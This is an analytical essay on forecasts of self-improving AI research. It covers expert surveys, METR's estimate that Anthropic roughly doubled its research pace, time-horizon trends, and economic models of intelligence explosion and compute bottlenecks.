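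Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies the effects of computing power on AI, expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards. Some of his more recent work weakens one argument against an intelligence explosion, which is that a company could run huge numbers of automated researchers but they might interfere with one another. Ord estimated that ten times as many AI agents running in parallel achieve as much as one agent given three to five times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. By the same rule, a thousand times as many agents would achieve as much as one agent given 27 to 125 times as many tokens. Clark reported in early October that Ord had hoped the losses would be larger, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

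### The AI Impacts surveys

Most AI researchers do not publish forecasts, so AI Impacts surveyed large numbers of them in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and in 2023 it added more conferences and a journal. About 15% of the people it contacted that year replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results.

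The surveys used two main wordings. One asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each of them better and more cheaply than people. In both cases, the surveys told respondents to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation |
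|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions are nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. AI Impacts put the two wordings to different respondents, so hardly anyone had to reconcile the two dates. One possible explanation for the gap is that the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and asked respondents to think of a job that machines would take over last. Thinking of a difficult job may make full automation seem further away.

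Some respondents gave the years in which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. The second method tended to produce later dates. AI Impacts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The 50% year comes from that average curve, and few respondents may have named it themselves.

A survey median is therefore a poor guide to the date itself. In 2023, two reasonable wordings gave medians 69 years apart, about five times the 13-year change in the median for tasks since the previous survey. Comparing surveys that used the same wording is safer, and the medians for both wordings moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Wording also matters less at the early end of the range, where the years given a 10% chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Readers need to know which question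 the researchers answered before comparing a reported median with any other forecast.

### Which disagreements are about the same event?

The table lists the main positions roughly in order of the event they concern, from the automation of AI research to the automation of all work.

| Who | Date of statement | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI research fully automated | Slightly over 50% in 2027 | No substantial slowdown |
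| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No slowdown |
| Clark | May 2026 | A leading model can train its successor autonomously | 30% for 2027, about 60% by end of 2028 | None given |
| Clark | October 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement possible | 2027 now more likely, no percentage | None given |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | None given |
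| Erdil | November 2026 | Software-only singularity | 10–20% within three years | None given |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year | No slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations | Median 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |
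| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, including a robotics test | October 2032 | None given |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

Kokotajlo, Mowshowitz and Clark make similar forecasts of almost the same event. If 2027 ends without automated AI research, that should give little reason to favor either Kokotajlo's view or Mowshowitz's over the other, because both gave it roughly even chances of happening by then.

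The dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil will be easier to settle. Patel summarised Kokotajlo's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as above 50% and Erdil's as around 20%. If none has happened by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, an onlooker should multiply the odds favouring Erdil over Kokotajlo by at least 1.6. If one has happened, the odds favouring Kokotajlo should rise by a factor of at least 2.5.

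Clark's forecast and the panel's median of 2050 are more than twenty years apart, partly because they use different definitions. An AI could do all of Anthropic's research and still be worse than a good lawyer or editor. But the definitions explain the whole gap only if AI takes decades to match people at such jobs after it can do AI research, and people who expect an intelligence explosion think that would take months or a few years. Someone who accepts the panel's median must therefore expect either that AI research will be automated much later than Clark thinks, or that automating it will have much slower effects.

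LeCun and Clark disagree less directly than their public positions suggest. LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, while Clark thinks they may be able to build their successors without much originality. Both could be right if AI systems automated the engineering and then stopped improving for lack of new ideas. But if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, Clark would, by his own test, end up close to LeCun's position.

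### Money, reputations and private information

Marcus argued in June that Anthropic did not want the slowdown it had proposed and was using the proposal to promote its expected stock-market listing. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026) also quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, who accused the company of warning about disaster and then racing ahead. A company that persuades investors it will soon automate research can raise more money, so its leaders have a reason to give early dates. The same predictions can also encourage governments to regulate the company, and Clark has used his predictions to argue that governments should be able to slow AI development.

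Staff at AI companies can also see unreleased models and internal measurements, which gives their forecasts for the next year or two some extra weight, but outsiders can seldom check that information. Clark's May forecast is easier to examine than most because he set out the public evidence for it. Christiano also has ties to a company, having recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke in a personal capacity and called for a pause that would cost OpenAI money.

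The doubters have interests too. LeCun has founded a company that develops an alternative to language models. Marcus has criticised these models for years and would lose standing if they automated research in 2027. Kokotajlo has a similar reason to defend early dates, because his reputation depends heavily on *AI 2027*.

Where people work does not predict their views very well either. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, expects an intelligence explosion sooner than Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind. The experts and superforecasters on panels mostly have less money at stake than company leaders and give later dates. But they also answered harder questions, and did so earlier in the year, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the difference comes from incentives.

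## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

According to the best public estimate, from METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR had access to internal data that outsiders rarely see, but its estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company. Some reports give much larger figures, such as an eightfold increase in the code engineers produce and a twelvefold increase in how productive staff feel. Experiments elsewhere have found smaller benefits, and in one of them AI made people slower. Some of these results seem to contradict one another only because they measure different things.

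### Code, personal output and overall progress

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that each engineer was adding about eight times as much code to its codebase as in 2021–2025, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code. The company acknowledged that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures, which appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

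A researcher's personal output rises by less than the amount of code, because researchers also read, discuss, plan and wait for results. If coding takes up a fraction f of someone's time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For someone who spends half the week coding, an eightfold gain in coding speed makes the whole job about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the overall speed. This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The extra experiments have some value, though probably less on average than the ones people would have run anyway. In a note about the eightfold figure, METR staff argued that AI had plausibly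 more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

Overall progress also depends on computer chips. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the chips to run them. Economists often represent this kind of limit with a formula such as

progress = labour^a × computing power^(1 − a)

where a, between 0 and 1, stands for how much progress depends on labour. If AI multiplied everyone's output by twelve and computing power grew no faster than before, progress would double when a is about 0.28. A twelvefold personal gain and a twofold gain for the company could therefore both be real. The formula does not tell us whether they are.

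Productivity claims are hard to assess partly because they can mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a strict interpretation of one such claim. If AI makes technical staff four times as productive, the company should be equally well off if it gave up AI and its staff instead worked four hours, at the same quality, for every hour they work now. The fourfold gain would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. The article considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. An employee answering a quick poll probably uses a looser meaning, such as how long today's tasks would have taken by hand, including tasks that nobody would have attempted without AI.

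### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews. It took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

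Besides benchmark scores, the data included training compute, improvements in algorithms, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents, according to METR's list, which thezvi reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR worked entirely from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

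METR's main measurement was that scores on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

Unreleased models strengthened the result by making a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more plausible. The public models alone could also be explained by one large jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. Three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR dated both released and unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so that all were on the same timeline. Anthropic had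 published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models.

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or statistical assumptions. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

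When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so that scores from different companies are not fully comparable. The first would weaken METR's main finding, while the second would mostly weaken the comparison.

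METR did not rely on the index alone. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that the true factor was around two, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The team was not unanimous. The table sets the figures for Anthropic side by side:

| Quantity | Factor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2021–2025 |
| Self-reported personal output, October 2026 | About 12 | The same work without AI |
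| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | The rate before October 2025 |
| The same growth under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | The rate before October 2025 |
| METR's judgment of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | March 2024 to October 2025 |

### How much of the increase is due to AI?

A company can also progress faster because it buys more chips, hires better people or happens on a good idea. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but found the other explanations harder to rule out. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the change was due to AI. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the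 acceleration.

If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. AI would then have made the work in October about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The full effect of AI would be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's staff already used AI before October 2025 and METR's starting rate includes that help.

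The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about twelve times as productive at their own work. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because personal gains do not translate directly into progress by the company.

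Bot Mutiny reports METR's conclusion that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions might come soon. METR also found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, such as a lack of chips, data or new algorithms, that might stop progress in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

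METR listed several ways its estimate could be wrong, besides the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, because automation of more research tasks might already be speeding up progress in ways it misses. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly everything in them.

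### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the key evidence from the public version. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks and some of the company's forecasts. METR could disclose that a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what the evidence was. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and making models more capable.

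Readers can check METR's reasoning about the index from the unredacted text, but not why most of the team settled on two when the index alone was consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The redacted evidence might be stronger than the published evidence, and METR's wording suggests it was important. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them.

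Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day the assessment appeared. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how it stood against its safety policy.

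His argument about other developers is reasonable for a description of a new training method but less convincing for a summary figure, since a rival could not copy an algorithm just from knowing how much algorithms had improved. Rivals might still learn from some of the redacted figures which kinds of research are producing results, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the figures are that informative.

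### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its own models. One danger it considers is that AI could speed up research so much that new capabilities arrive before the company can prepare for them. METR reviewed the part of two of these reports that covers this danger.

In the first, from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

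By August the question was whether AI had already doubled the pace of research. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its pace. The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. The private version of its assessment, which METR could read, was less definite than the public one. It gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

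In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not write the review. In a comment quoted by thezvi, she said that her reading of the review and Anthropic's policy was that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

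The August report's "less than two" and METR's "about two" conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period. METR's central figures imply a factor of about 1.7, not counting any help AI already gave before October 2025, so the result on Anthropic's measure could be above or below two. With so much uncertainty, Anthropic cannot use a threshold of exactly two to decide when to act unless it also decides in advance how to treat estimates close to two.

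### How much of the work does Claude lead?

In September, Anthropic published another measure, an "R&D automation index" of how far AI has taken over each part of the company's research and development. The share of the work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

This is a large change in six months, but it does not mean that research became 26% more productive or that a quarter of it needed no people. If the work Claude leads had previously taken 26% of employees' time and now took none, they could do everything in 74% of the original time, making them about 1.35 times as fast. Supervision takes time, so the gain would be smaller, though Claude may also work faster than people and speed up the tasks it does not lead. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If they counted too much work as led by Claude, the share would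 be too high, but the increase would still be informative as long as their standards stayed the same.

OpenAI's figures on how often agents finish research assignments without help come from ordinary work inside the company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that such data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. He attributed the gap to the messiness of real work, whereas benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He also found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's time horizons had implied.

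Naam's evidence is closer than any benchmark to the work that matters. But employees choose which tasks to give an agent, and they probably choose harder ones as models improve. A two-hour assignment in October may be more difficult than one in June, so a constant success rate could hide real progress. A fixed set of tests avoids this problem only by leaving out the changing, poorly defined work that Naam is concerned about.

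### Can AI choose and judge experiments?

AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments, so that a company learns more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the test that influenced Clark's forecast, directly measures how well models choose experiments. The same coding agent carries out the experiments for every model, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

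Twenty-four human experts attempted the test's problems, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt was the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 chip-hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier was 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from slightly more efficient than the best expert attempts to more than four times as efficient. Its average run cost about one-thirtieth as much as a human attempt.

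TasteVal reports a doubling time of 3.0 months since December 2025 for the multiplier, and 14.6 months for the quality of the final result. The two are compatible because most research problems have diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 10 chip-hours, 68 after 20 and 70 after 40. If one model reaches 70 after 20 chip-hours and its successor reaches it after 10, the multiplier has doubled from 2 to 4. But both models might finish at 71 if there is little left to gain on that problem or neither has a better idea.

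Which trend matters more depends on what limits progress. If a company has many moderately good ideas and too few chips to test them, models that reach useful results sooner are very valuable. If it needs better ideas than anyone has had, the slower trend is a better guide. The faster trend covers less than a year, and its confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months. The trend in final quality showed no break at the end of 2025, when the multiplier began to rise faster.

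Anthropic's AI Safety Taste Evaluation (TASTE) tests the choice of what to study, which TasteVal leaves out. The benchmark is built from experienced researchers' preferences among research proposals. Humans often disagree about proposals, so the test uses cases on which they agree. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with about 77% for human researchers. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, because a model that recognised a good unpopular idea would lose marks. Models also showed weak judgment in METR's November tests, where they designed no useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported. Companies can easily train models by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics, but judgment is much harder to train this way.

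A whole research project tests all these skills together. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports two shadow evaluations, in which AI agents work on a question that human researchers have studied but not yet published results on, so the agents cannot look up the answer. The questions came from papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

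Two papers are a very small sample. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of its submissions, so two ordinary human papers would both be rejected more than half the time, although the study did not follow the conference's procedure. The study also used models older than Opus 5.5. It is still useful evidence because the agents succeeded at the engineering but produced unacceptable research, which agrees with what METR heard at Anthropic about AI assistance and autonomous work.

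### Experiments with software developers

None of the evidence from AI companies comes from a randomised experiment, but METR ran one in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they used it, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

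The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They already knew their code very well, which left less for the AI to contribute, and they spent time checking and correcting its suggestions. The models they used are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect in late 2026.

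The error in the developers' beliefs is more relevant today. They thought their work took 0.8 times as long with AI as without it, but it took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. People who use AI may notice the effort it saves more than the time it adds. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their twelvefold gain would really be about eightfold. An error of this size would not explain most of the difference between the polls and METR's estimate for the company. The rest would have to come from larger errors, how employees understood the poll question, or limits such as the supply of chips.

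*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports on a follow-up that METR began in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result clearly differed from no effect.

METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the experiment had begun to exclude the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. A company whose staff depend on AI as heavily as Anthropic's would have the same problems with a randomised trial, which would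 also slow its research.

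## Why do some forecasters expect self-improving AI so soon?

Some forecasters expect self-improving AI by 2027 or 2028 because the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing rapidly. They also expect AI to speed up its own development once it does enough of the research, so that progress outpaces this trend. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project combined both arguments with METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace and concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

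### Extending the trend

METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that it had grown faster from 2024. Later data supported this, with METR (2026) measuring a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 on a revised set of tasks.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at about the 16 hours beyond which it considers its measurements unreliable. A working month is about 167 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon needs log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings to get there. The date depends heavily on the doubling time:

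| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counted from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | June 2027 |
| 7 months | Almost 24 months | Spring 2028 |

METR's November update suggests that the faster rates have continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour week to a working month would take about two more doublings, or seven and a half months at that rate. The earlier blog post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had "irresponsibly" extended a four-month doubling time to 2030, and reached a horizon of one working month by the end of 2027. If the November figures are right, progress is slightly ahead of that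 projection.

METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But a good fit does not explain why the horizon grows or how long it will keep growing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed the fast pace since 2024 largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark. A company could multiply this training cheaply while it used a small share of the company's chips, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The author therefore expected doubling times to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. The November figures showed no such slowdown, though most of that period is still to come.

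Other forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, described their reasoning in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a post about the first months of 2026. He wrote that many people think an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader replied that a junior software developer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks is not necessarily ready to direct a project for years. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not show how quickly an AI company could train a model to direct long projects.

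### What a long time horizon leaves out

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. According to Naam in an essay for the blog Noahpinion, METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about three hours. Reaching a working month from there takes 5.8 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability would therefore expect that milestone about ten months later than one who accepts 50%.

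Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon much further. If the S-shaped curve described earlier passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at three hours, it reaches 99% at roughly four minutes. This is only a rough guide, because METR has warned that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. METR would also need many more short tasks to measure a 99% horizon directly. The calculation still illustrates how a model could complete some week-long tasks and need frequent checking. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others.

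The tasks must also be ones a computer can mark, and work that passes an automatic test may still be poor. A March entry in METR's *Notes* reported that people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to verify, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. By those estimates, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 320 hours on the tasks that are easiest to verify and five to eight hours on ordinary company work.

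Naam found a much larger gap. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, Naam estimated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert a capabilities index into METR's time horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap probably arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce OpenAI's gap from 33 times to about three, close to Redwood Research's figure for company tasks.

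If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay the dates in the table by about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam thinks the delay will be longer because he finds that the gap is growing. But employees may be giving agents harder tasks than before, so his data are not enough to tell whether he is right.

The measurements are also less certain near the top of the scale. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models when it appeared, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a horizon. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help with the 16-hour ceiling, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them because paying many professionals to spend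 a month on the same task would be slow and expensive.

Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would have to guess how long a horizon AI needs to automate research. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that a six-month horizon, which the fast trend would reach in early 2028, would be enough to double the pace of research at AI companies. METR assessed that Anthropic's pace had already about doubled by October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. If METR is right, AI became this useful to researchers at a much shorter horizon than *METR Time Horizons* guessed. This favours early dates, although an AI that doubles the pace of researchers may still be far from replacing them.

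### How AI could accelerate its own development

The theory behind an intelligence explosion needs more than AI that helps with research. Each improvement must also make the next one come sooner. Economists who study research use a simple model for this. Let A be the level of a company's software, meaning how much its AI systems can do with a fixed stock of chips, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

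growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The parameter λ measures the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the growth; if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half as much growth after the software has doubled in quality.

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it, better software gives the company more or better researchers on the same chips. If R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes

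growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. With λ = 0.8 it takes about 1.15 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would then take just under three years in the first case and ten years in the second. At the threshold, where λ equals β, they would take five years.

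I. J. Good assumed, in effect, that λ was larger than β. In that case the model, taken literally, predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time. This is impossible, because there must be some limit to how much any program can do with a given chip. The model is useful only for the period before software gets close to that limit.

Even if the ratio of λ to β is below 1, there could be a long burst of fast progress, because R could jump when AI replaces human researchers. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, a tenfold jump would at first make growth 6.3 times as fast. Growth would then slow with every doubling, returning to its old rate after about 13 doublings. The jump would be smaller if the new AI researchers had to wait for chips.

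Researchers estimate the ratio by comparing how much software improved with how much research effort went into it. If efficiency doubled 1.4 times while effort doubled once, the ratio was 1.4. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, at Epoch AI, applied such methods to several kinds of software in 2024 and got about 0.8 for chess programs and 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), at the research organisation Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a median of 1.2. If we spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the ratio has about a 58% chance of exceeding 1.

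Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both estimates apply only after AI can do all the research, so they aren't forecasts of when that will happen.

AI companies bought more chips at the same time as they hired more people, so even better statistics can't easily separate the effects of the two in the historical data. Some of the apparent return to research effort may be a return to computing power. If so, the ratio for research effort alone would be lower than the estimates suggest.

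### Scarce computing power

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and better software does not create more chips. The earlier formula for a company's progress, labour^a × computing power^(1 − a), gives a rough idea of how much this limits progress. Todd reported an estimate that AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive by early 2026, and calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Those two numbers imply that a is about 0.39.

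A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research division gives a similar value. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI asked them what their team would give up for three months to keep its best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of its staff or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of the staff with agents are as productive as everyone without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.67. Losing the computing power would slow the team as much as losing the staff if *a* is about 0.41, which implies that agents make the team's overall progress about 1.23 times as fast. People would presumably give up their least useful colleagues and experiments first, so the benefit may be smaller.

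With a fixed stock of chips and a = 0.4, research effort in the model grows only as A^0.4, so the loop accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2.5. At λ = 1.2 and β = 1, each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the last, although the same values produced acceleration when chips were not a limit. On the even spread used above, the chance that the ratio exceeds 2.5 is about 17%, compared with 58% for a ratio over 1. Whether an intelligence explosion happens at all could therefore depend on the compute bottleneck.

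This formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, σ, is 1. If σ is greater than 1, a company with enough AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is less than 1, progress approaches a ceiling however many researchers the company adds.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion on existing chips. When they measured a company's computing power relative to the size of the largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, so they effectively found a value of roughly zero, which means almost no substitution.

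Which of these models is right depends on whether small experiments can reveal what will work in a large AI model. If they can, clever researchers can learn a great deal from tests that use little computing power. If important effects appear only at full scale, experiments have to grow with the leading AI models, and a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of them each year. Data from four companies cannot show which view is right.

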